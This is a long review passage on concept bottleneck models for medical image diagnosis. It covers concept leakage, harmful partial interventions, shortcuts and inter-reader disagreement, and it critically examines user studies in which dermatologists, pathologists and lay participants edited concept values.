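Proposed repairs restrict what a concept value can carry:

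- *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* runs the predictor many times with random parts switched off, rounds each answer and averages the results. The average still expresses doubt, and accuracy on the uninformative data stayed near 50 per cent.
- *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training loss that penalises task leakage. Inter-concept leakage also fell substantially, although the loss did not target it.
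- Almudévar and colleagues use the information bottleneck, a principle under which a value should keep what it needs to convey its concept and discard the rest.

Removing leakage usually reduces accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, so some researchers would rather make leakage harmless. They propose two conditions: an unnamed part of the model should hold all the diagnostic information that the list omits, and the information about each named concept should stay in that concept's own value. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* proves that even when a model meets the second condition exactly and the first as closely as desired, a correct override can still increase the error by any amount.

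### Findings read from the wrong part of the image

A concept predictor can also produce the right value from the wrong part of the image. Covering the edge of a lesion should change the value for "irregular margin", but covering a corner of the image should not. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) cites 2024 work showing that concept bottleneck models often fail this kind of locality test.

One cause is inaccurate labels. *Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026) points out that a radiology report describes a whole examination, often with several views, and seldom says which image shows which finding. A developer who takes concept labels from reports may therefore label an image with a finding that is visible only in another view. On that image, the predictor can lower its training loss only by using something else that tends to accompany the finding.

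Heatmaps are a convenient way to check which part of an image a concept predictor uses, but they may be unreliable. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) applied three common heatmap methods to an ordinary chest X-ray classifier and found that they seldom highlighted the same pixels. A radiologist then scored the explanations for 60 X-rays from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Most heatmaps scored 0, and many marked clear lung or areas outside the lungs. A strange heatmap for "irregular margin" could therefore mean that the predictor uses the wrong part of the image, or only that the heatmap method works badly.

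Covering part of the image tests more directly whether the network depends on it, although a grey square over a lung may look like a finding. *Certified, Not Explained* instead erases image patches within the network's computation, which guarantees that the network can depend only on the patches that remain. The paper states that this guarantee does not cover plausibility. A network may provably use only the left half of a scan and still misread it.

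Repairing a concept requires someone who knows where the finding is in the image. In the tuberculosis model of Huy and colleagues, a doctor removed misleading examples, which improved the model's localisation but slightly reduced its accuracy.

### Linked findings and missing ones

Overriding one finding doesn't change the findings linked to it, so the head can receive an unusual combination of values. Suppose a shadow on an ultrasound image leads a model to predict both an irregular margin and an irregular shape, each at 0.7. If the radiologist corrects only the margin, to 0, the head receives a combination that was rare in training.

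*Harmful Partial Interventions* suggests that such combinations are one reason why correcting some concepts can be worse than correcting none. The researchers trained models on bird photographs with 50 concepts and had a program insert the true values in 512 random orders. The models performed well once every concept was corrected, because they had been trained for that. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, predictions were at some point worse on average than before any correction. A clinician who checks three findings and stops would also leave the concepts only partly corrected.

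One repair is to update related concepts automatically when the radiologist corrects one. If only 10 per cent of smooth-margined lesions in the training data had an irregular shape, the software could lower the irregular-shape value to about 0.1 when she corrects the margin to smooth. This saves her work on typical lesions, but it also changes a value she never checked, and the new value will be wrong for a lesion that has both a smooth margin and an irregular shape. The interface would at least have to show her which other values had changed.

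*Harmful Partial Interventions* adds a training penalty for every correction that increases the error. This reduced the share of correction orders that were harmful from 91.2 to 51.4 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, but found that a weaker response to all corrections, including helpful ones, could explain it. When the researchers held the uncorrected predictions fixed, the penalised model kept 8.5 per cent of the original harm from a first correction, but only 9.3 per cent of the benefit.

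They found the same trade-off on breast ultrasound, using a related training method that prepares a model for the worst possible set of corrections. They compared this model with one trained for the average set. A program took the corrections from expert BI-RADS labels. The table shows the average change in diagnostic loss for models trained and tested on the same collection of images.

| Image collection | Harm avoided | Benefit lost |
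|---|---|---|
| Private hospital set | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| BUSI | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.039 | 0.073 |

In each collection, the method lost about twice as much benefit as it avoided in harm. The models in this study predicted concepts poorly, and a separate test on 146 patients gave a result in the same direction that could have been due to chance. Even so, if a manufacturer reports only that corrections rarely do harm, its model may hardly respond to them.

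Clinicians cannot override a finding that is missing from the model's list of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues produced this situation by training a model on robots with six types of foot and testing it on robots with ten types. For a robot with an unfamiliar foot, every foot concept was correctly marked "absent", and the model could not record whether the foot was pointed or flat. After a program had corrected every concept, the model classified 77 per cent of these robots correctly, compared with 92 per cent of the others. This suggests that medical models could be tested by inserting the true value of every concept and looking for groups of patients whose diagnosis is still often wrong.

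Concept embedding models, which pass extra image information to the head, did not solve the problem. The vectors contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, and a small classifier trained on those robots recovered it 99 per cent of the time. But the head had learned from familiar feet and couldn't use that information. The remaining fix is to add the missing concept, but someone has to notice first that it is missing.

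### Shortcuts and implausible links

A model may also use clues that have nothing to do with disease, such as the make of scanner or text that a technician typed on the image. If the clue is one of the model's concepts, this is easy to test by overriding it. For example, if changing "scanner type" changes the diagnosis, the model is using a shortcut.

Thapa and colleagues built a debugging tool on this idea in October 2026 and tried it on ovarian ultrasound from the Mayo Clinic and on chest X-rays from CheXpert. They left the existing image network unchanged, translated its features into scores for named concepts (34 for the ovarian images and 10 for the X-rays), and added a simple head. An algorithm, not a clinician, then chose the overrides:

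1. For each wrong diagnosis, it looks up the true one and ranks the concepts by how strongly each affects the score for the true diagnosis.
2. It sets the top-ranked concept to 0 or 1, then tries every combination of the top two, and so on, until the diagnosis becomes correct.
3. The researchers retrain the head on the edited concept values, paired with the true diagnoses.

Accuracy gains were small. Accuracy stayed at 85.0 per cent on the main ovarian test set, rose from 74.0 to 75.3 per cent on a set that differed from the training data, and rose from 57 to 59 per cent on the chest X-rays. The evidence about scanner types and text marks comes only from individual cases presented as illustrations.

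The algorithm also doesn't check whether the new concept values are true. Suppose the model wrongly calls an ovarian mass malignant, and the mass does have a solid part. Deleting "solid component" might correct the diagnosis, but it would also remove a correct finding. An edit that corrects the diagnosis therefore doesn't prove that the edited concept was a shortcut. Clinical experts reviewed predictions and edits for the ovarian images, and their review is better evidence on this point than the change in diagnosis.

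Even with accurate concepts, the head may connect them to diseases in ways no doctor would accept. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, address this by having a radiologist decide which of 11 findings each of six diagnostic labels can produce. Their head describes how diseases cause findings and then reasons backwards. The probability that finding k is present, given the diseases a patient has, is

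P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) × Π(1 − ηⱼₖ)

The product Π runs over the patient's diseases, ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j to finding k, and λₖ allows for findings that none of these diseases explains. If λ is 0.05 and η is 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.2 for heart failure (invented values), the chance of seeing opacities (whitish areas) is 34 per cent with pneumonia alone and 47 per cent with both diseases. The software then uses Bayes' rule to find the combination of diseases that best explains the predicted findings.

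Using 40,083 chest X-rays and their reports, the researchers compared this model with a version that learned its own links. The AUC was 0.797 with the radiologist's links and 0.763 without them. Both versions used the same concept predictor, so the difference came from the head. The version that learned its own links had linked a collapsed lung to an "unremarkable" X-ray, with a strength of 0.46. A radiologist who marked an image as unremarkable in that version might have raised the model's estimate of a collapsed lung.

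Nobody made overrides in this study, so it did not test any benefit for correction. The robot experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues showed that a sensible-looking constraint can make corrections less useful. One radiologist drew all the links. The concept labels and the diagnoses both came from matching phrases in the same reports, so the AUC partly measures how consistently radiologists word their reports.

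A milder repair lets any concept affect any diagnosis but trains the head to rely most on the concepts that clinicians rank as important. Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove one concept at a time during training and penalise the model unless those concepts affect the diagnosis most. On blood-cell and skin images, this improved classification of images from unfamiliar sources, where shortcuts tend to fail. It can't help if the shortcut is inside the concept predictor, as when a scanner mark raises the value for "irregular margin". A hospital would have to compare concept accuracy between scanners to find that kind of shortcut.

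### What happens when researchers delete the concepts

Some papers mask a model's concepts, setting them to zero, to test whether the model uses them. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, June 2026) did this with ultrasound scans for placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous condition in which the placenta grows too deeply into the womb. The model predicts 45 concepts and one of three severity levels. The test automatically masked every concept whose score exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the AUC for severity fell from 86.67 to 84.14 per cent. With a threshold of 0.1, which masks far more concepts, it fell to 70.21 per cent.

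The steady decline is good evidence that the head depends on the concept values, but it is no evidence that the values match their names. If someone shuffled the 45 labels on the screen, so that "placental lacunae" (blood-filled spaces in the placenta) appeared beside the number for some other finding, the masking results would be identical, because the program deletes numbers and does not use the labels. A leaking model would also pass this test. In the invented breast example, setting 0.9 and 0.6 to zero would also destroy the model's ability to recognise cancer.

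Checking whether a concept matches its name requires comparing the model's predictions with concept labels, and the results of that comparison are much weaker. The concept AUC for these scans never exceeded about 72 per cent, however many concept labels the researchers used in training. Concept accuracy reached 86 per cent, but a model can score well on a rare finding by always predicting that it is absent.

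Yang and colleagues used a concept embedding model for comparison. With concept labels for 40 per cent of the training images, it had an AUC of 85.16 per cent for severity but only 51.47 per cent for the concepts, where guessing gives 50. An average over 45 concepts could hide a few that the model recognised well. More probably, most of the information about severity reached the head through vectors that carried little information about the findings they were named after.

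Two radiologists also examined heatmaps for individual concepts and agreed that the highlighted regions matched the intended findings. This is some evidence that the concepts match their names, but it doesn't show that the predicted values are correct, because a heatmap can highlight the lacunae exactly even when the model predicts that there are none.

### When experts disagree about the finding

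All these tests compare the model with labels, and the labels are themselves opinions. In the breast ultrasound study of Bunnell and colleagues, for example, the two radiologists agreed much better on margins than on posterior features. Their kappa scores adjust the observed agreement, pₒ, for the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If a finding had two equally common options, readers would agree by chance on 50 per cent of lesions. The kappa of 0.730 for margins would then mean that they agreed on about 87 per cent of lesions, and the kappa of 0.309 for posterior features that they agreed on about 65 per cent. Two radiologists would therefore disagree about posterior features on roughly one lesion in three. A simulation that treated one radiologist's labels as the truth would count the other's overrides on those lesions as errors.

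The head can also give the wrong risk when clinicians disagree about what a concept means. Suppose the radiologist who labelled the training images called a margin irregular only if it was plainly jagged. Of the 100 lesions she labelled irregular, 80 were cancer, so the head learned to give such lesions a risk of 80 per cent. A colleague who later uses the model also calls milder cases irregular, which adds 50 lesions, of which 10 are cancer. When the colleague overrides the model and enters "irregular" for one of these, her entry is correct by her own definition, but the model reports a risk of 80 per cent when the true figure is 20.

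An override can therefore be "correct" because it matches the reader who labelled the training data, a panel's consensus or the clinician's own reading. The training reader's usage is the one to use for predicting what the model will do, even if most radiologists would call her too strict. The clinician should presumably enter what she believes in the patient's record.

Using a panel makes the reference labels less dependent on one person. For the BUS-BRA images, Lai and colleagues had a radiologist and a sonographer label each lesion independently, without seeing the pathology or the model's predictions, and a more experienced reader settled every disagreement. Their models were still less accurate than always choosing the most common answer, for every group of BUS-BRA descriptors.

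Settling disagreements between readers also hides them, because a margin that divided the readers gets the same label as one that everyone called irregular. Developers could instead keep the votes and enter 0.67 when two of three readers see an irregular margin. But Collins and colleagues found that models trained only on definite labels respond poorly to such values, so training would have to include the votes too.

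Before a hospital lets its radiologists override concepts, it could check whether they define them as the developer did. The radiologists would label a sample of the developer's images without seeing the model's output, and the hospital would calculate kappa between their labels and the training labels for each concept. Where agreement is low, the hospital could train its staff in the developer's definitions or lock that concept, so that a radiologist who disagrees with the model's value for it would reject the diagnosis instead of changing the value.

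## An experiment in which dermatologists changed concept values

In the experiments described so far, a program usually made the corrections. The exceptions relied on crowd workers, a medical student and a person with no medical training. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) gave concept sliders to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology and logged how the participants used them. The researchers also ran a larger version in which 104 lay people played blackjack.

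### The task and the model

Each doctor diagnosed ten photographs from SkinCon. Every photograph showed either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, and the doctors chose between the two. Beforehand, all 12 had agreed or strongly agreed that they could diagnose skin diseases from images.

The model was a concept bottleneck using the 22 of SkinCon's 48 concepts that occur at least 50 times. It got 91.2 per cent of the concept values and 88.5 per cent of the diagnoses right on its test set, but only seven of the ten diagnoses right on the study images.

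The screen showed the photograph, the model's diagnosis and a scrollable list of findings, each with a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Moving a slider updated the diagnosis at once. Every doctor had both the model and the sliders, and half also saw saliency maps.

### What the doctors changed

Seven doctors made a total of 93 changes, and five others never used a slider. The published averages imply that the seven made these changes in 32 of the 120 readings (a reading is one doctor looking at one image). Four doctors without saliency maps did 27 of those 32 readings, and two doctors made almost 60 of the changes. The results therefore reflect a few doctors' habits more than those of dermatologists in general.

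Furby and colleagues classed 48 changes as error corrections because the doctor moved a slider once and left it within 0.1 of either end. They classed the other 45, including repeated moves and values left in the middle, as adjustments, which they took as signs of doubt or of curiosity about the model. Neither label depends on whether the change was right. At least seven of the "corrections" confirmed the model's finding because they left the value on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off, as when a doctor moves a slider from 0.7 to 1.

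The doctors with saliency maps made only 11 changes, all of them adjustments. On five readings, they moved a single slider and apparently returned it close to where it had started. They seem to have been testing the model rather than correcting it.

The doctors probably left most wrong values unchanged, and their behaviour was far from oracle correction. If the concept predictor made errors at its test-set rate of about 9 per cent, each doctor would have seen about 19 wrong values among 220, or about 230 across all 12 doctors. The doctors changed only about 80 values, and some of those may already have been right. However, the error rate on these ten images could have been different, and a doctor has little reason to correct a finding that she considers irrelevant.

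Doctors also used the sliders less as the session went on. Use fell sharply among doctors with saliency maps, while in the other group it fell at first and then partly recovered. Furby and colleagues think doctors needed the sliders less once they had learned how the model behaved, but accept that the novelty may simply have worn off.

### More accurate findings, but no better diagnoses

The seven doctors who changed concept values were correct in 55 of 70 readings (78.6 per cent), and the five who changed none were correct in 39 of 50 (78.0 per cent; p = 0.46 for the difference).

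A study of this size could easily miss a useful effect. The doctors' scores had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so a trial would need more than 40 doctors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. The doctors also chose whether to use the sliders, so the two groups may have differed in skill or confidence from the start.

The dermatologists' changes mostly improved the precision and recall of the concept values or left them steady, judged against SkinCon's labels. Precision is the share of findings marked present that are present, and recall is the share of present findings that are marked present. The model's diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same after one to three changes and fell after more. Only 14 of the 93 changes switched the diagnosis.

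Furby and colleagues conclude that the model relies on different concepts from the ones doctors consider important. This is plausible, but there are other candidates:

- The researchers trained the head to separate malignant images from all others in SkinCon. The findings that best distinguish melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis may have little weight in such a head.
- A slider left at 0.6 may be an unusual input for the head.
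- Partial corrections can do harm, as Lai and colleagues note.
- Leakage could have made the original values more useful to the head than true ones.

An oracle correction, which sets every concept to its SkinCon label, would narrow this down if it were run on the same ten images. If the diagnosis stayed wrong, no doctor could have fixed it by setting the sliders to match those labels.

### Did the sliders help doctors trust the model the right amount?

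In the 32 readings where doctors changed concept values, their final answer matched the model's initial diagnosis 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent in the other 88 readings (p = 0.03). The model was right on 70 per cent of the images. Furby and colleagues infer that overriding concepts helped doctors match their trust to the model's accuracy, and that doctors who made no changes trusted the model too much.

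Disagreement with the model may well have led doctors to move the sliders, rather than the other way around. A doctor who sees a keratosis in a photograph that the model has classified as malignant has much more reason to move them than a doctor who agrees with the model. Agreement would then be lower on readings where doctors moved the sliders, even if doing so had no effect on their trust.

Of the 88 unchanged readings, 50 came from the five doctors who made no changes and 38 came from the seven who used the sliders on other images, so the comparison also doesn't separate doctors who used the sliders from doctors who didn't. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test was one-sided and a two-sided test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.06. Both tests treat readings by the same doctor as independent.

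Even if doctors agreed with a model exactly as often as it was right, that would not show good calibration. Suppose a model is right on seven images out of ten and a doctor agrees with it on seven. If those are the seven it got right, she diagnoses all ten correctly. If she instead accepts all three of its mistakes and four of its correct answers, her agreement rate is still 70 per cent, but she diagnoses only four correctly.

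The published totals allow a rough estimate of how often the doctors accepted the model's right and wrong diagnoses. Seven of the model's ten diagnoses were right, so it was right on 84 readings and wrong on 36. The doctors agreed with its initial diagnosis on 93 readings and were themselves correct on 94. If each reading was a choice between two diagnoses, they accepted about 75 of the 84 correct diagnoses and about 18 of the 36 wrong ones. Accepting half of the wrong diagnoses could be automation bias, or the same photographs may have been hard for both the doctors and the model. A group of doctors diagnosing the images without any help would have distinguished between these explanations.

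Furby and colleagues also report that doctors' agreement with the model rose by almost 13 percentage points, to 78.1 per cent, after the doctors made changes, and they interpret this as a rise in trust. But that figure counts a doctor as agreeing if their diagnosis matched any the model had displayed. There were only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor whose changes switched the model's diagnosis saw both and was bound to match one. Agreement with the model's last diagnosis was 65.6 per cent, the same as with its first.

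### How far the task was from a clinic

Furby and colleagues list the dermatology study's small sample and missing clinical information as limitations. The doctors had no patient history, no high-quality diagnostic images and only one photograph of each lesion. The researchers chose two conditions with clear visual differences to compensate.

In practice, a dermatologist who is unsure about a lesion can take a biopsy, but the study allowed only "melanoma" or "seborrhoeic keratosis" as answers. The doctors identified 88.3 per cent of the melanomas and 68.3 per cent of the keratoses. Some may have called doubtful lesions melanoma because missing a melanoma is worse than mistaking a keratosis for one, but a simple accuracy score counts both mistakes equally.

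In a closing survey, the doctors' average answer on whether the explanations helped them understand causality was 3.0 out of 5. Those who had made changes averaged 3.33, and those who hadn't averaged 2.60. Self-selection could explain that gap too.

### The same sliders in a card game

The lay study had some of the comparison groups that the dermatology study lacked. Its 104 participants, mostly university staff or students, each played 15 games of blackjack, the first without the model. The researchers scored each move against a published strategy guide. The concepts were properties of the cards, such as the total in the player's hand.

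Half of the participants used a model that recommended the right move 98.9 per cent of the time. The other half used a degraded version, which was right 81.3 per cent of the time because its training cards had aces and sevens in a different design. The table shows the average percentage of correct moves. Without the model, the average was 74.4 per cent.

| What participants had | Accurate model | Degraded model |
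|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Move and concepts, no sliders | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Sliders, made changes | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Sliders, made no changes | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Sliders and saliency maps, made changes | 83.4 | 86.6 |
| Sliders and saliency maps, made no changes | 83.4 | 83.5 |

People played better when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the recommended move (p = 0.042). The evidence that editing the concepts helped is weaker. People who changed values did better than those who left the sliders alone only when the model was degraded, and the overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.195). With the accurate model, people who could read the concepts but not change them played best.

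This pattern makes sense because the accurate model's concept values were 99.8 per cent correct, which left almost nothing to fix. Of the 52 people who had sliders, 23 used them, and these 23 seem to have noticed the difference between the models. They made 65 per cent of their 243 changes to the degraded model, and 72 of those counted as error corrections, compared with 11 for the accurate model. They changed wrong values at a steady rate throughout the session but changed correct values less often as it went on. Lay people can evidently find errors in a short list of simple facts about playing cards, but "plaque" and "scale" are harder to judge in a photograph of skin.

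### Reading the findings compared with editing them

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that the effect of the sliders in the dermatology study can't be separated from the effect of having a model at all, because the study had no groups that saw only the diagnosis or only uneditable concepts. They also object to using sliders for yes-or-no findings, since a user may not know what a middle value means.

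They ran the missing comparison with 705 lay participants, randomly assigned to four levels of support. In one study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they distinguished between two species of sparrow. The model classified 80% of items correctly. It used six concepts, which participants in the fourth group could switch on or off. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

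| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

Letting people edit the concepts raised accuracy by at most one percentage point over letting them only read the concepts. About a third of those who could edit never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the sparrow results, the editing group's accuracy rose to 86 per cent, significantly higher than with the model's answer alone. The remaining participants may have been more motivated. The researchers doubt that motivation explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email study. This supports their view a little, but motivation might matter more for unfamiliar birds than for everyday emails.

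The study also measured how selectively people edit. In the sparrow task, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concept values and 5 per cent of the correct ones. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of opinion, they changed 22 and 9 per cent. If every change was final, editing at these rates makes the concept list more accurate only when more than about 13 per cent of the sparrow values, or 29 per cent of the email values, are wrong to begin with. The dermatology model got about 9 per cent of its concept values wrong. Dermatologists presumably spot errors in skin findings better than lay people spot errors in descriptions of birds, but Furby and colleagues do not give these rates for their doctors.

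### Was it the first such study?

*A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, March 2024) reported an experiment in which eight ophthalmologists could adjust a model's concept scores. *Nature Communications* published the work in April 2025. Furby and colleagues later described theirs as the first human studies of how people and concept bottleneck models work together on a shared task. That claim is easier to defend if it is limited to studies that logged and analysed the individual changes, as theirs did.

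The ophthalmologists, all from Beijing Tongren Hospital, distinguished three kinds of tumour at the back of the eye using angiograms and ultrasound. The model scored 103 concepts and displayed the ten strongest. Wu and colleagues say that each doctor diagnosed the cases alone and with the model, two months apart so that the doctors would not remember the cases. The six junior doctors' accuracy rose from 51.9 to 65.5 per cent with the model, while the two senior doctors' accuracy stayed at 91.4 per cent.

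The 42 per cent boost in diagnostic accuracy that the abstract reports for the juniors is the relative rise in their F1 score, from 38.5 to 54.7. Their accuracy rose by 13.6 percentage points. Their baseline was also low. In the test set, 39 of the 58 patients had melanoma, so if the doctors read that set, they would have been right 67 per cent of the time by always answering "melanoma". The F1 score is the fairer measure here because it also reflects how well the doctors recognised the two rarer tumours.

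The juniors benefited more than the dermatologists did, but the benefit can't be attributed to overriding, because the comparison was between doctors with no model and doctors who could both read and adjust a model's concepts. The juniors might have gained just as much from only reading a list of ten findings that they would otherwise have missed.

Some other papers describe corrections as clinical when no clinicians took part. *NeRD* (2026) reports a "clinician intervention" on skin images that raised accuracy from 80.8 to 85.8 per cent with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. The corrections came from the dataset's annotations, and a program applied them only to cases the model had misdiagnosed, so they could not have lowered accuracy.

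## Interface studies with pathologists and other specialists

The dermatology slider experiment logged each change that doctors made to a concept. Other studies of specialists using similar controls come mostly from human-computer interaction researchers, who want to know whether a tool is usable and suits the way doctors work. They typically watch a few specialists try a prototype for an hour or two, then collect ratings and comments. Most of these studies measured preference, and few measured accuracy. Specialists can prefer a tool that slows them down or makes their diagnoses no more accurate, so results on preference, speed and accuracy need to be treated separately.

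### Steering an image search with concept sliders

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours), a search tool built at Google. A pathologist who is unsure about a biopsy enters the image, and SMILY returns similar images from past patients with their diagnoses. She compares them with her case and decides for herself. But two images can be similar in many ways, so a search might match the amount of connective tissue when she cares about the shape of the glands.

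SMILY therefore lets her refine the search. She can crop the image to one region, mark good examples among the results, or move a slider for a named concept such as "fused glands". Like post-hoc concept bottlenecks, the sliders rely on a direction for each concept:

1. A general-purpose pretrained network turns each image into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that acts as the image's position in space. Images that look alike lie close together.
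2. Two pathologists label which concepts are visible in 100 images.
3. For each concept, a linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates images with the concept from images without it. A vector V at right angles to that boundary points towards more of the concept.
4. When the pathologist moves the slider to +0.5, SMILY replaces her query q with q′ = q + 0.5·V and shows the images nearest to q′.

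The network doesn't change, and a new slider needs few labels. Directions learned from 20 labels had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those learned from all the labels, where 1 means the same direction.

A pathologist who raises the "fused glands" slider in SMILY is asking to see other patients whose glands are fused. She isn't claiming that this patient's glands are, and SMILY computes no diagnosis for the slider to change. In a concept bottleneck, moving the slider would enter a finding for this patient and recompute the result. The study is therefore evidence about how specialists use concept controls, but not about whether they can correct a model's findings.

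Cai and colleagues first tested whether the sliders worked as labeled. Two pathologists rated how much of a concept was present in search results for 40 images, without knowing which results came from a slider. The average rating was 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it. Another pathologist saw the images without the concept names and guessed what each slider controlled. The pathologist named most of the concepts correctly, but for the fused glands slider also suggested three other concepts, two of which tend to occur with fused glands in real tissue.

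The negative end of a slider was harder to get right. When users lowered "fused glands", they expected to see separate glands, but the search sometimes returned tissue with no glands. The researchers then retrained such directions using images of the opposite finding as the contrast instead of random images. An "irregular margin" slider in a concept bottleneck is similarly ambiguous, because 0 could mean a smooth margin or no visible margin.

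### What pathologists did with the sliders

Twelve pathologists with 1 to 20 years of experience then assessed six prostate images each. They used SMILY for three images and a conventional interface that listed similar images in order for the other three. The researchers chose images on which pathologists had previously disagreed.

All 12 participants preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally", four "much more" and one "slightly more". They rated the images they found with it as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and reported less effort (2.8 against 3.3). Neither diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) nor confidence differed significantly between the interfaces. Cai and colleagues present this as no loss of accuracy, but with 36 readings per interface, the study could have missed a sizeable loss or gain. They accept that detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.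 The study also tested all of SMILY's refinement tools together, so the preference can't be attributed to the concept sliders alone.

According to the logs, participants using the conventional interface paged through results, moving on 2.6 pages on average. With SMILY, they mostly stayed on the first page and refined the search. A typical adjustment with the concept sliders took 15 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for choosing example images. Participants said the sliders made them think about which features mattered. One said the list of concepts reminded them of features they would not otherwise have considered.

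Some participants used the fused-glands slider to explore borderline cases. The extent of gland fusion helps separate grade 3 prostate cancer from grade 4, so they looked at past diagnoses as they moved the slider up and down, and judged where their own patient fell. Others used the sliders when they were stuck. One participant had been marking examples that all contained a lot of stroma, the supporting tissue around the glands, and used the sliders to get rid of it.

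Participants also used the refinement tools to test the algorithm. When SMILY returned surprising images, they wondered whether the search was wrong or whether they had missed something in the patient's tissue. To find out, they removed a feature they suspected of causing the surprising results and ran the search again. If those results disappeared, the feature was probably the cause. Several dermatologists in the later slider experiment seem to have experimented in a similar way, so some slider movements may have been tests rather than corrections.

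This kind of testing can mislead the user. If a pathologist suspects grade 4 and raises "fused glands", more grade 4 cases will appear because she has asked for a feature that grade 4 tumours tend to have. The new results seem to support her suspicion, but they contain no new information about her patient. One participant worried about this, asking how much of the response was "[me] putting in my subjective interpretation". Cai and colleagues found no sign of worse decisions, but they warn of confirmation bias and suggest that the software could point out when a refinement has strengthened the case for a diagnosis the user wasn't considering.

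### Overriding one criterion in a brain tumour grade

xPath, a prototype from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), does let a pathologist change a finding and see the diagnosis change. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *xPath*, designed it for grading meningioma, the most common primary brain tumour in adults. The grade affects treatment, since grade 1 tumours can be treated with surgery or radiotherapy, while grades 2 and 3 often need both.

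Pathologists grade meningiomas by World Health Organization rules. The main ones are:

- Grade 3 requires at least 20 mitoses (dividing cells) in ten consecutive high-power fields, the areas visible at 400 times magnification, or one of several rarer patterns.
- Grade 2 requires 4 to 19 mitoses, or tumour cells invading the brain, or at least three of five features: crowded cells, prominent nucleoli, loss of the normal whirling architecture, dead tissue, and clusters of small cells. Two tumour subtypes also count as grade 2.
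- Grade 1 applies when none of these criteria is met.

Six AI models and two simple rules supply values for eight criteria, and the software applies the WHO rules to those values. The models serve as the concept predictor, and the WHO rules serve as the diagnosis head, which a doctor can check by hand, as with TI-RADS.

Suppose xPath counts five mitoses, finds none of the other criteria and suggests grade 2. A pathologist could check the result like this:

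1. She sees the suggested grade and, below it, the list of criteria. An arrow marks the mitotic count as the one that produced the grade.
2. She clicks on the mitotic count, which opens a list of small images, one for each supposed mitosis. Each comes with a probability, a confidence level and a saliency map.
3. She clicks on an image, and the viewer moves to that cell on the full slide, where she can zoom in and look at its surroundings.
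4. She decides that two of the five cells are neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and clicks "decline" for each. The count falls to three.
5. No criterion for grade 2 remains, so the suggested grade changes to 1.

She can also skip the individual cells and right-click on a criterion to set it to "found", "not found" or "uncertain". A coloured bar then shows red for a confirmed abnormality, green for a confirmed normal result and orange for anything unconfirmed or uncertain. The uncertain option lets her record doubt without choosing a number, which the dermatology sliders did not allow.

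As in the thyroid example, the effect of an override depends on the other findings. When three of the five features are present, removing one lowers the grade if nothing else supports grade 2, but leaves it unchanged if there are 25 mitoses. The 2021 WHO guidelines also added molecular changes in the tumour to the criteria, and a pathologist who disagrees because of a molecular test would need an output override.

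### More correct grades, but slower work

The 2023 journal version, *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (Gu, Liang and colleagues), reports the same user study as the preprint, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Eight residents, two fellows and two attending pathologists from three American centres took part online. Each graded one case with an ordinary slide viewer without AI and one to four cases with xPath. An experienced pathologist's diagnosis served as the correct answer.

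Participants graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with xPath (85 per cent) and 7 of 12 with the viewer (58 per cent). Gu and colleagues conclude that xPath made grading more accurate, but they report no significance test. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.12, even when all 32 gradings are treated as independent. They weren't independent, because one participant contributed four of the 20 xPath gradings. Participants who learned xPath faster graded more cases with it, which may have raised its score.

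The comparison also can't isolate the value of override, because xPath found the suspicious cells, pointed to the busiest areas of the slide, suggested a grade and accepted corrections, while the viewer did none of these. The paper reports that participants overrode results "at times", but not how often or how many of the overrides were right. A version of xPath with the same evidence and no way to edit it might have done just as well.

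Participants spent an average of 7 minutes 13 seconds on a case with xPath, 1 minute 17 seconds more than with the viewer (p = 0.050). The researchers had expected xPath to be faster, but they observed that participants kept their usual routine and checked the AI findings as well. One participant explained that a closer look was necessary because some images were open to "competing opinions" about whether a cell was dividing.

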